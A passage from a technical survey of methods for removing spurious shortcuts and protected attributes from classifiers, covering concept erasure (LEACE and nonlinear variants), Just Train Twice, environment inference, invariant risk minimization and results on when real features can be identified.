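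Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can learn nothing about an attribute if and only if the average feature vector is the same for every value of the attribute, or equivalently, if every feature has zero covariance with the attribute. No linear classifier can then achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, which includes the usual training losses.

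The LEACE method meets this condition while changing the features as little as possible on average. It first rescales the features so that they have equal variance and are uncorrelated. It then removes the directions that covary with the attribute and reverses the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, it removes a single direction. Developers need the attribute's labels to fit the method, but not to apply it to new examples.

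The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose one feature is 0 for every woman, and is equally often 1 and −1 for men. Both averages are 0, so the condition holds, yet the square of the feature separates women from men perfectly. Something similar happens with real features. He and colleagues applied LEACE to features of celebrity photographs from four vision models, with 85 pairings of a task and an attribute to erase. On the data used for fitting, a linear classifier had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for the erased attribute, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, and small neural networks between 0.86 and 0.90.

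Equal averages over a whole dataset also allow differences within each class. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from the features that the language model BERT computed for short biographies. A classifier then predicted each person's profession from those features. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between how often it correctly classified women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased features, the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE had equalized the average features of women and men across all the biographies together, so the retrained classifier could still treat women and men in the same profession differently.

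If features predict a collapsed lung, and collapsed lungs go with chest tubes, the features will also predict tubes, even if they contain nothing about tubes beyond the diagnosis. He and colleagues proved that a linear method can remove this link across the whole dataset only by weakening the signal for the diagnosis or by leaving differences between patients with the same diagnosis. On the X-rays, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that removes the tube's effect within each diagnosis, much as Lu and colleagues' extra label column does, kept it at 0.865. After either method, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes with an AUROC of about 0.77, compared with 0.87 before any erasure.

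### Erasure in language models

Researchers have responded to these leaks with nonlinear methods. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) presents a method that removes nonlinear dependence step by step and tracks how much useful information is lost in the process. The trade-off was better for more capable language models, whose features separate different concepts more. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the erased concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, which also leaves less room for other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a better trade-off than earlier methods across several language models, without using labels for the main task.

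Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can, without doing damage, stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering an attribute, unless its developers know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the features could encode the attribute like a cipher, and nobody could find it to remove it.

Removal can also fail when someone trains the model further. Some methods try to delete a language model's knowledge of a whole topic, but a little retraining often brings it back. According to *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), this happens partly because these methods edit the network's inner layers and ignore the embeddings of individual words. In tests on 18 concepts, editing the embeddings too reduced the accuracy the model regained after retraining by up to 33% compared with existing methods.

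A recoverable trace of an attribute does not always affect the model's behaviour. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen job applicants, with written instructions not to discriminate. The instructions worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. They then computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between texts about Black and white people, and between texts about men and women. At every layer, they moved the activity for each input to the midpoint along the directions of these two differences.

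The edit brought the bias below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It lowered scores on a general knowledge benchmark by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It also worked when the only racial cue in the CV was a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College, although the researchers had derived the directions from separate texts that signalled race in other ways. A newly trained classifier might still have recovered race from the edited activity, but the hiring decisions no longer depended much on race. Racial and gender bias were both named failures, and the college test presented racial bias in a new form. Karvonen and Marks did not test for bias by age, pregnancy or disability.

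### An attribute nobody recorded

Better erasers can remove more of a recorded attribute, but even a perfect one does not affect an unrecorded attribute unless the two are correlated. A small invented regression illustrates this.

Suppose a feature of a chest scan has the value 2h + 3p, where h is 1 at hospital A and −1 at hospital B, and p is 1 if the patient was lying down and −1 if sitting. The developers recorded the hospital but not the posture. All the patients are healthy, so the label is the same for every scan.

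One dataset has a single scan for each combination of hospital and posture, so the two are unrelated. With one metadata column, β is the sum of h × f divided by the sum of h², which is (5 − 1 − 1 + 5)/4 = 2. In another dataset, hospital A mostly scans patients lying down and hospital B mostly scans them sitting. The correlation between hospital and posture is 0.6 in that dataset, and β is 38/10 = 3.8.

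| Hospital | Posture | Feature | Scans, unrelated | Residual, unrelated | Scans, correlated | Residual, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lying | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| A | Sitting | −1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −4.8 |
| B | Lying | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4.8 |
| B | Sitting | −5 | 1 | −3 | 4 | −1.2 |

In the unrelated dataset, the regression removes the hospital signal completely and leaves posture untouched, with an average gap of 6 between lying and sitting patients both before and after. Posture accounted for 9/13 of the feature's variance, or 69%, and now accounts for all of it, so the later layers of the network receive a cleaner posture signal. If posture predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the network could come to rely on it more, much as the group DRO classifier came to rely on the watermark.

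In the correlated dataset, the regression removes some of the posture signal along with the hospital signal. The gap after removal is 3.84, which is the 6 points due to posture multiplied by 1 − 0.6². With a correlation of 0.2, the same formula gives 5.76, so a weak correlation removes little of the posture signal. Even at 0.6, every lying patient has a positive residual and every sitting patient a negative one, so a classifier could still identify posture without error. In real features, which are noisy, the smaller gap would make posture harder to detect.

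Developers can try to exploit such correlations by removing something broader than a single attribute. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange were helpful, using features from three language models. They wanted the predictions not to depend on who had written the answer. To do this without labelling the writers, they removed the 50 directions in the answers' features that covaried most with users' descriptions of themselves. They used labels for country, reputation and other attributes only to test the result and to fit a conventional eraser for comparison.

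On the programming site Stack Overflow, using the profiles reduced the gap between countries in how often the classifier recognized helpful answers from 11.5 points to 2.0, while the eraser that used country labels reduced it to 3.4. Removing 50 random directions left the gap at 10.8, so the profiles did supply the relevant information. However, using them lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 for the eraser with labels. On the site about the English language, the profiles were poor predictors of how active a user was. Using them reduced the gap between more and less active users from 9.6 points to 6.5, while the eraser with activity labels reduced it to 3.6.

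## Just Train Twice: giving more weight to examples a first model gets wrong

Erasing an attribute requires labels for it, at least on the examples used to fit the eraser. Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from Liu and colleagues, doesn't require group labels for the training data. A model that relies on a shortcut makes mistakes on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so JTT uses a first model's mistakes as a rough substitute for those labels.

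### Two rounds of training

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop after T passes through the data.
2. Run this model on the training examples and collect the ones it gets wrong. This is the error set, E.
3. Copy the examples in the error set so that each appears λ times, and leave the others as they are.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged dataset in the ordinary way.

The second model therefore minimizes

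λ Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the examples in E + Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the rest.

Liu and colleagues chose T = 60 and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, and T = 1 and λ = 50 for CelebA. T has to suit the dataset, because a first model that trains for too long memorizes the exceptions and leaves the error set nearly empty. On Waterbirds, the final model did well when T was between 40 and 60 and worse outside that range. Lokhande and colleagues point out that if the first round fails, the second does too.

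Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out why a weak first model errs mostly on minority groups. Suppose the background matches the bird in a share ρ of the training pictures, and the first model's answer follows the background in all but a share ε of pictures, whatever the bird. The model is then wrong on ε of the matching pictures and on 1 − ε of the mismatched ones. By Bayes' rule, mismatched pictures make up

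(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

of its errors. With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, that is 72% of the errors, although mismatched pictures are only 5% of the data.

The real error set is less pure. Liu and colleagues inspected it with the group labels they had kept from the method. It contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, or 49 of the 56, and these made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. Their figures imply an error set of roughly 257 images. From the same figures one can estimate what the second model trains on once each of those images appears 100 times:

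| Group | Share of training images | Share of error set | Share in second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 1% | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 27% | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 19% | 16% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 53% | 48% |

In the original data, waterbirds are 85% of the pictures with a water background and 2% of those with a land background. In the second round of training they are about 68% and 56%, so the background is no longer much help in predicting the type of bird.

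More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model misclassifies them because waterbirds are rare in the training data overall. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters much more than the particular images. JTT approximates the weights that a developer with group labels could have set directly.

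### Comparison on four datasets

Liu and colleagues tested JTT on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to decide whether a person has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify the relation between two sentences, and the shortcut is negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. Comments that mention groups such as Muslims or women are toxic more often than others, so a model can treat the mention as a sign of toxicity.

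They compared JTT with ordinary training, with group DRO, and with two other methods that use no group labels in training. CVaR DRO ("conditional value at risk") trains on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. Learning from Failure trains two models side by side. The first has a loss function that favours easy examples, and the second gives more weight to examples the first does badly on. The figures are worst-group test accuracies in percent.

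| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO (group labels in training) | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points below that of the best method on each dataset.

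CVaR DRO also concentrates on high-loss examples, but it reselects them throughout training. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the selected examples varied between 1% and 10%. When Liu and colleagues made JTT recompute its error set every 10 passes, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%.

JTT came closest to group DRO on CivilComments, but probably not by correcting the shortcut. Toxic comments of every kind were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, while non-toxic comments that mentioned a demographic group were almost absent. An error set made up entirely of toxic comments would give a ratio of about 8.8, because only 11% of the training comments are toxic. The first model had apparently classified nearly everything as non-toxic, and JTT then gave more weight to the rarer class. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two classes does about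 as well as group DRO on this dataset.

### The group labels used for tuning

All these results depend on settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure fell further, to 44.1% and 24.4%. Tuning for the average tended to select weaker regularization and longer training, which let a network memorize the rare examples.

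JTT doesn't require anyone to name the failure for training, but it does for tuning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that JTT "still requires the practitioner to be aware of any spurious correlations".

Part of JTT's advantage may also have come from the tuning. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method on the same four datasets and selected by worst-group validation accuracy. Ordinary training averaged 73.5% worst-group accuracy and JTT 74.1%. On CelebA, ordinary training reached 79.7%, up from 47.2% in the earlier comparison. Showing the model each class equally often, which requires no group labels in training, averaged 76.2%.

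When Idrissi and colleagues then selected models by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 19.7 points for JTT and 15.6 for ordinary training. Group DRO fell from 80.5% to 65.6%, even though it still had a group label for every training example. That is below the 73.5% that ordinary training reached with group labels only in the validation set, so on these datasets the labels helped more in tuning than in training.

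One reply is that tuning needs very few labels. Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth of its size, or 119 images, and JTT still reached 86.9%. With a twentieth, about 60 images, it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA it lost nothing even with a twentieth, or 993 images. (The caption to these results places the drop on CelebA, but the figures and the main text both place it on Waterbirds.)

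The Waterbirds figure understates how many images a developer would need in practice. The 119 images from the balanced validation set include about 14 waterbirds on land, and finding that many in the skewed data would take about 1,200 images. The CelebA result is more encouraging, because at the rate in the training data, 993 photographs contain only eight or nine blond men, and that was apparently enough. With many groups, though, accuracy on the single worst one becomes a noisy guide for choosing a model, and *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) reports that averaging accuracy over the three worst usually selects better models.

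Using a small validation set means fewer labels are needed, but someone still has to know to label the background. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, add that a developer who already has such a set can simply retrain the network's last layer on it. In the results that Garg and colleagues collected, this reached 92.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA, more than JTT on both. Nguyen and colleagues also retrain only the last layer and report better results than JTT.

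### Choosing a model without group labels

The simplest substitute is accuracy on the worst class. Over 12 datasets, Yang and colleagues found that stopping training by this criterion left worst-group accuracy 2.4 points below what the best possible stopping point gave, while stopping by overall accuracy left it 10.2 points below. The criterion can work on CelebA because blond men are less than 1% of all the training photographs but almost 6% of the blond ones, so a model that fails on all of them loses nearly seven times as much accuracy on the blond class as it does overall. Failures on a small group inside a large class would lower that class's accuracy much less.

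Even with a reasonable criterion, however, JTT barely beat ordinary training when there were no group labels in training or validation. It averaged 60.1% over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training. It gained 19 points on one set of chest X-rays but lost 12 on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA.

Other researchers infer groups for the validation set too. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) train a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network and use its predictions in place of the unknown attribute. They group the validation images by true label and this classifier's prediction, which gives four groups on Waterbirds and CelebA, and keep the model that performs best on its worst group.

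Pezeshki and colleagues train two networks, each on half of the data. When one network is confidently wrong about an example from the other's half, the algorithm often replaces that example's label with the wrong answer, which makes both networks rely more on the shortcut. The algorithm then treats every training or validation example that either network gets wrong at the end of training as a likely exception to the shortcut, and group DRO can use the resulting groups.

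Garg and colleagues split each class into examples that a first model gets right and examples it gets wrong, then train separate outputs for the two parts. They choose settings by accuracy on the worst inferred group. The table gives worst-group test accuracies in percent.

| Method | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Yes | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Tsirigotis and colleagues | No | 86.1 | 86.5 |
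| Pezeshki and colleagues, with group DRO | No | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| Garg and colleagues | No | 88.0 | 86.1 |

These methods match or beat JTT without labels for background or gender, but they assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the real feature. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot isolate the minority examples if those are also easy to learn. It also brought no benefit on handwritten digits in which eights were rare, scoring 93.7% against 93.9% for ordinary training. On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches are a shortcut to "benign", its AUROC for lesions without a patch was 0.924, against 0.922 for ordinary training.

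Reweighting also requires at least a few exceptions in the training data. Tsirigotis and colleagues trained models to name the shape of a coloured object held by a robot arm, showing each shape in only half of the colours. JTT had no pictures of the missing combinations to repeat, so on a test with every combination it scored 48.9%, close to the 47.7% from ordinary training. Their own method scored 80.5%, an improvement they attribute to the pretrained network rather than the inferred groups.

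Some newer results without group labels still rely on a carefully prepared validation set. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) presents POTER, which reached 89.3% on Waterbirds when its developers ignored the group labels and selected by average validation accuracy, and 90.9% when they used the labels. But POTER also used the validation images as a reference for weighting the training data, and the balanced backgrounds in those images reflect prior knowledge of the failure. The paper limits the finding to validation data that represent the test data.

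*SAGE* (2026) retrains the last layer on generated images instead of the curated validation set. This did slightly worse than the curated set on Waterbirds (88.6% against 89.7%) but much better on CelebA (up to 82.6% against 62.8%). One reason may be that the curators had discarded most of the majority-group photographs to balance the set, so the result depended on which ones they kept.

Selection without labels can also do harm. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) tested a selection rule that used no group information, and the rule always chose the setting with the lowest validation loss. Average accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but worst-group accuracy fell by 12.6 points. The paper concludes that anyone aiming for worst-group accuracy needs group labels or a justified proxy for them. Researchers can justify a proxy on Waterbirds by comparing it with the real groups, but a developer facing an unknown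 failure doesn't have the real groups to compare it with.

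## Environment inference: guessing the groups from a biased model

JTT uses a first model's mistakes to choose which examples to repeat. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), introduced by Creager and colleagues, uses a biased first model to divide the training data into groups, so that developers can apply a method that normally requires group labels.

### Invariant learning

Invariant learning starts with data from several sources, or environments, such as hospitals, countries or years. A real feature should relate to the label in the same way in every environment, but a shortcut often doesn't. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows that stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but the difference suggests that it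 won't hold everywhere. Developers usually destroy this information by shuffling their data. For example, the makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, spread similar mixes of writers over the training and test sets.

Let Φ turn an input into features. Φ is invariant if a single classifier using those features is the best possible one in every environment. For the usual losses, this means that

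E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e₁] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e₂]

for any two environments and any feature value h that occurs in both. Inputs with the same features then have the same average label, whichever environment they come from.

Searching for such features directly is difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) in its practical form minimizes

Σ over e of [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

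Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, Φ gives the model's final score, and w is a number that multiplies the score. Training keeps w at 1. The gradient shows whether a slightly different w would lower the loss in that environment. If it would, the model is overconfident or underconfident there.

To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Shape therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in all three environments, while colour does so 85% of the time across the training data.

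A model that uses only colour and is 85% confident in every answer has a score of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. In the first environment it is right 80% of the time, so the gradient is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80), or 0.087. In the second it is right 90% of the time, so the gradient is −0.087. The penalty squares these gradients, so it is positive. A model that uses only shape, with 75% confidence, has a gradient of zero in both environments. IRM needs environment labels because if someone pools the two environments, the colour model is right exactly as often as its confidence implies, and its penalty also falls to zero.

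Group DRO would not solve this problem, even if its groups were the two environments. Its guarantee covers mixtures of the two, and in every mixture the colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of images, so colour predicts the label better than shape does. IRM aims to cover environments outside that range.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) does not always succeed. Arjovsky and colleagues' proof assumes linear relations and enough environments that differ sufficiently from one another. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalizes worse. Creager and colleagues also cite a comparison over several image datasets in which neither IRM nor its relatives consistently beat ordinary training when every method used the same model selection.

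### How EIIL divides the data

1. Train a reference model, usually in the ordinary way, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments. Adjust these probabilities by gradient ascent to make the reference model's IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Assign the examples to environments according to the probabilities, and train a new model on them from scratch, using IRM or group DRO.

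In their Proposition 1, Creager and colleagues describe the ideal case, where the reference model relies only on the shortcut. The split that violates invariance most then puts every example where the shortcut matches the label in the first environment and the rest in the second. On Colored MNIST, the red images would all have one label in the first environment and the opposite label in the second. Shape would still predict the label correctly 75% of the time in both, so a model that ignored colour would satisfy the invariance condition. The proposition also states that if the environments are fixed and differ in how often the shortcut matches the label, a model that relies only on the shortcut violates invariance the most.

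An inferred split can be more useful than the original environments. In Colored MNIST, the share of images of a given colour that have a given label differs by 0.1 between the original environments. In the ideal split, it differs by 1, the largest difference possible.

When the reference model is very confident, the procedure amounts to putting the model's errors in one environment and its correct answers in the other, the same division JTT uses. With this simpler rule, EIIL scored 69.0% on Colored MNIST, about the same as with the full procedure.

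### Results with inferred groups

The table gives test accuracies in percent. The methods in the last row, IRM on Colored MNIST and group DRO on the other two datasets, received the true environments or groups.

| Method | Colored MNIST, all images | Waterbirds, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.8 | 60.3 | 61.6 |
| EIIL | 68.4 | 78.7 | 67.0 |
| True environments or groups | 65.5 | 84.6 | 69.8 |

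On Colored MNIST, EIIL did slightly better than IRM with the original environments. Creager and colleagues used IRM's default settings without further tuning, and they mention an earlier criticism that good results on this dataset can come from tuning on the test data.

A high score on Colored MNIST can also be misleading. Creager and colleagues ran Learning from Failure, which trains a biased and a corrected model side by side, with its default setting. It scored 90.0% on the test, though the best possible shape classifier scores 75%. The same model scored 15.0% on the training data because it had learned to answer the opposite of what the colour suggested. The test reverses the link between colour and label, so a model that still depended entirely on colour got the highest score.

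On Waterbirds, EIIL closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. It put most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in the same inferred environment. The reference model was trained for one pass through the data, and models trained for longer worked less well. Creager and colleagues suspect that early in training, a network relies on easy features such as the background. A developer who did not suspect the background would have had little reason to stop after one pass.

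The CivilComments result, like JTT's results, depended on group labels for tuning. Creager and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to choose the settings of every method, including those of EIIL's reference model. The reference model they selected gave the same answer for every comment, so all its errors belonged to one class, and the two inferred environments were the toxic and the non-toxic comments. The improvement from 61.6% to 67.0% therefore came from treating the two classes as groups, without any information about which comments mentioned Muslims or women. JTT's improvement on this dataset probably had a similar cause.

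Creager and colleagues also altered a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They resampled the training data so that 94% of people in two of four groups defined by race and sex earned more than that, against 6% in the other two, and reversed these shares in the test data. Ordinary training reached 31.1% test accuracy and EIIL 78.8%. EIIL's result depended on how it split the data, since IRM with random environments reached 17.6%. But they tried 20 settings for each method and kept the one with the best test accuracy, so the test data also served as a validation set.

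### When the reference model relies on the right feature

EIIL treats whatever the reference model relies on as the shortcut. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST to test what happens when that assumption is wrong.

Suppose only 5% of the labels are flipped. Shape then matches the label 95% of the time and colour still matches it 85% of the time, so ordinary training learns mainly shape and does well on the test. If the reference model relies on shape alone, the split that violates invariance most puts the images whose shape matches the label in one environment and the 5% with flipped labels in the other. The digits 5 to 9 have opposite labels in the two environments, so shape appears unstable. Colour matches the label 85% of the time in both, so it appears invariant. The final stage of training therefore discards shape and keeps colour. A model that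 used only colour would be right on 10% of the test images.

In the experiments, EIIL matched or beat IRM when more than 20% of the labels were flipped. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, it failed, while ordinary training performed well. When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with one they programmed to use only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level, which confirms that the reference model caused the poor results at lower noise levels.

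EIIL can therefore repair a model that relies on a shortcut but ruin one that doesn't. A developer who doesn't know whether a model has a problem, or what the problem is, can't tell which will happen. Creager's later thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), still leaves open how to choose the reference model. One suggestion is to collect validation data with the kind of change developers expect in use, then pick a reference model that does much worse on it. The developers would not have to label the shortcut, but they would need a good idea of where it fails.

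Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, try to avoid the need for a strongly biased reference model. Their network has several outputs, one for each environment. The algorithm assigns each example to the output that predicts it best, and trains the outputs to differ from one another. One extra loss term stops the environments from copying the class labels, as they did on CivilComments. Another discourages splits that make the current invariant model's features look unstable. Huang and colleagues report that the method depends less on the starting model than EIIL does. But it still infers the environments from inputs and labels alone, and any method that does so is limited in what it can achieve.

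### Two worlds with the same data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that inputs and labels alone cannot determine which features are invariant. The argument starts with two ways that data like Colored MNIST could have arisen.

In one world, shape is the real feature and matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2. In the other world, colour is the real feature and matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2. In both worlds, the two labels are equally common, and for a given label, shape and colour match it independently of each other. The table gives the percentage of images of each kind.

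| Matches the label | Shape real, env. 1 | Shape real, env. 2 | Colour real, env. 1 | Colour real, env. 2 | Pooled, either world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 60.0 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 59.5 | 63.75 |
| Shape only | 15.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| Colour only | 20.0 | 22.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 21.25 |
| Neither | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

Pooling equal numbers of images from the two environments produces the last column in both worlds. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data has no basis for treating the two worlds differently, so whichever feature it relies on is misleading in one of them. Collecting more pooled data only measures the last column more precisely. Environment labels make the real feature easy to find, because it is the one whose match rate stays the same across environments.

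Lin and colleagues prove that this holds beyond the example. Any pooled data that arise from real and misleading features in this way could also have come from another process with a different set of real features.

They also built the second world as a dataset, MCOLOR, where colour is the real feature and shape matches the label in only 10% of test images. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

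| Method | Colored MNIST (shape real) | MCOLOR (colour real) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well on both. On MCOLOR, EIIL was more than 60 points worse than ordinary training.

MCOLOR is arguably contrived, since people who collect handwritten digits want to know which digit is which. In most benchmarks the shortcut is the feature that a model learns first, and methods such as EIIL and JTT do well for that reason. Lin and colleagues accept that such assumptions can hold, and ask researchers to state them openly. But the knowledge that shape matters in handwriting comes from people, not from the pooled data. With a chest scan, nobody may know which of two patterns is the disease and which comes from the scanner. JTT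 gets this kind of knowledge from the group-labelled validation set it needs for tuning. Examples of good behaviour for training a language model can be ambiguous in a similar way, since they may fit more than one aim.

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for graphs, which can represent molecules as atoms joined by bonds. Each of its artificial graphs contains a real piece and a misleading piece. In one example, the real piece contradicts the label in 20% of the graphs in both environments, while the misleading piece does so in 10% of the graphs in one environment and 30% in the other. Both pieces contradict the label 20% of the time in the pooled data, so swapping which piece is real leaves that data unchanged, and any learning algorithm must fail in at least one of the two cases.

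Some methods for graphs create extra training data by recombining pieces from different graphs, and Chen and colleagues show that this can make the problem worse. If a method mistakes the misleading piece for the real one, it keeps that piece with its label and attaches real pieces from other graphs at random. In the new data, the real piece matches the label only half the time, so it is useless for prediction, while the misleading piece predicts the label as well as before.

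### What extra information can settle the question

Lin and colleagues propose using facts that developers often already have, such as the time or place of each observation. Their method, ZIN, trains a small network to assign examples to environments from these facts alone. Like EIIL, ZIN looks for the split that most violates invariance, but it trains the invariant model at the same time.

The restriction to outside facts is essential. EIIL can move each example separately, so it can always find a split that makes even a real feature look unstable, as it did with shape. ZIN can't do this if its outside facts meet two conditions. Once the real features are known, the facts must give no further information about the label, and for every misleading feature, some split based on the facts must make its relation to the label vary. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions,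 ZIN finds the real features when both conditions hold, and that it can fail if either is not met.

In one simulation, the shortcut was right 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second. Using only the time of each example, ZIN reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment, almost the same as the 85.5% IRM reached with the true environments. Ordinary training reached 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%.

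The choice of outside facts affected results on real data. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognize types of land cover from satellite measurements outside Africa, then tested them in Africa. Ordinary training scored 58.3%, ZIN with climate data 62.5%, and ZIN with latitude and longitude 66.1%. They attribute the weaker result with climate data to its violating the first condition, because climate itself helps predict what grows in a place.

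ZIN was tested on a version of CelebA where the task was to detect smiles and gender was the shortcut. It received other recorded attributes in place of gender. With one attribute, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ordinary training. With seven, including blond hair and glasses, it was 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. Part of the improvement may come from attributes that stand in for gender, since hardly any of the blond people in CelebA are men.

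Developers need to know less to use ZIN than to label groups. They don't have to know that gender is a shortcut, and a record of time or place might expose several shortcuts that nobody has thought of. But they can't fully check the two conditions without knowing which features are real and which are misleading. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) builds on ZIN's method of assigning environments.

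Chen and colleagues instead try to replace outside facts with two assumptions about the data. First, the relation between each misleading piece and the label must vary across environments. Second, either the real pieces or the misleading ones must be more strongly related to the label throughout. The second assumption rules out their own example, where the pooled pieces are equally good predictors. It does not separate the two worlds of Lin and colleagues, because colour is the better predictor in both environments of both worlds. Chen and colleagues' method also requires an assistant model sensitive to changes in the environment, so developers again need to know something about what the first model has learned.

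True environment labels separate the two worlds, but they are not always enough. According to *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), several sets of features are more likely to pass as invariant when there are few environments. Its method spreads probability over all of those sets instead of picking one, so developers can at least see that the question is open. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives conditions under which only one set passes: leaving out a real feature must break invariance, adding a misleading one must break it too, and a misleading feature must not exactly make up for a missing real one.

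*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) explains that when one such assumption fails, a set that omits some of the label's direct causes can pass as invariant, and when another fails, so can a set that includes effects of the label, such as colour in Colored MNIST. Assumptions about the form of the data can replace some of the environments. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) notes that methods for finding causes in a single environment typically assume that noise is added to the effect of the causes, or make a similar assumption. With several environments that vary enough, a weaker assumption about the noise is sufficient.

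How much the environments differ can matter more than how many there are. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a shortcut's behaviour varies between environments. If it doesn't vary at all, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the real features. In one setting, the number of examples needed falls with the square of this variation, so doubling the variation cuts the number to about a quarter. The paper also constructs cases where an exhaustive search would find the real feature from a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm could, if a related search problem is as hard as the paper assumes.

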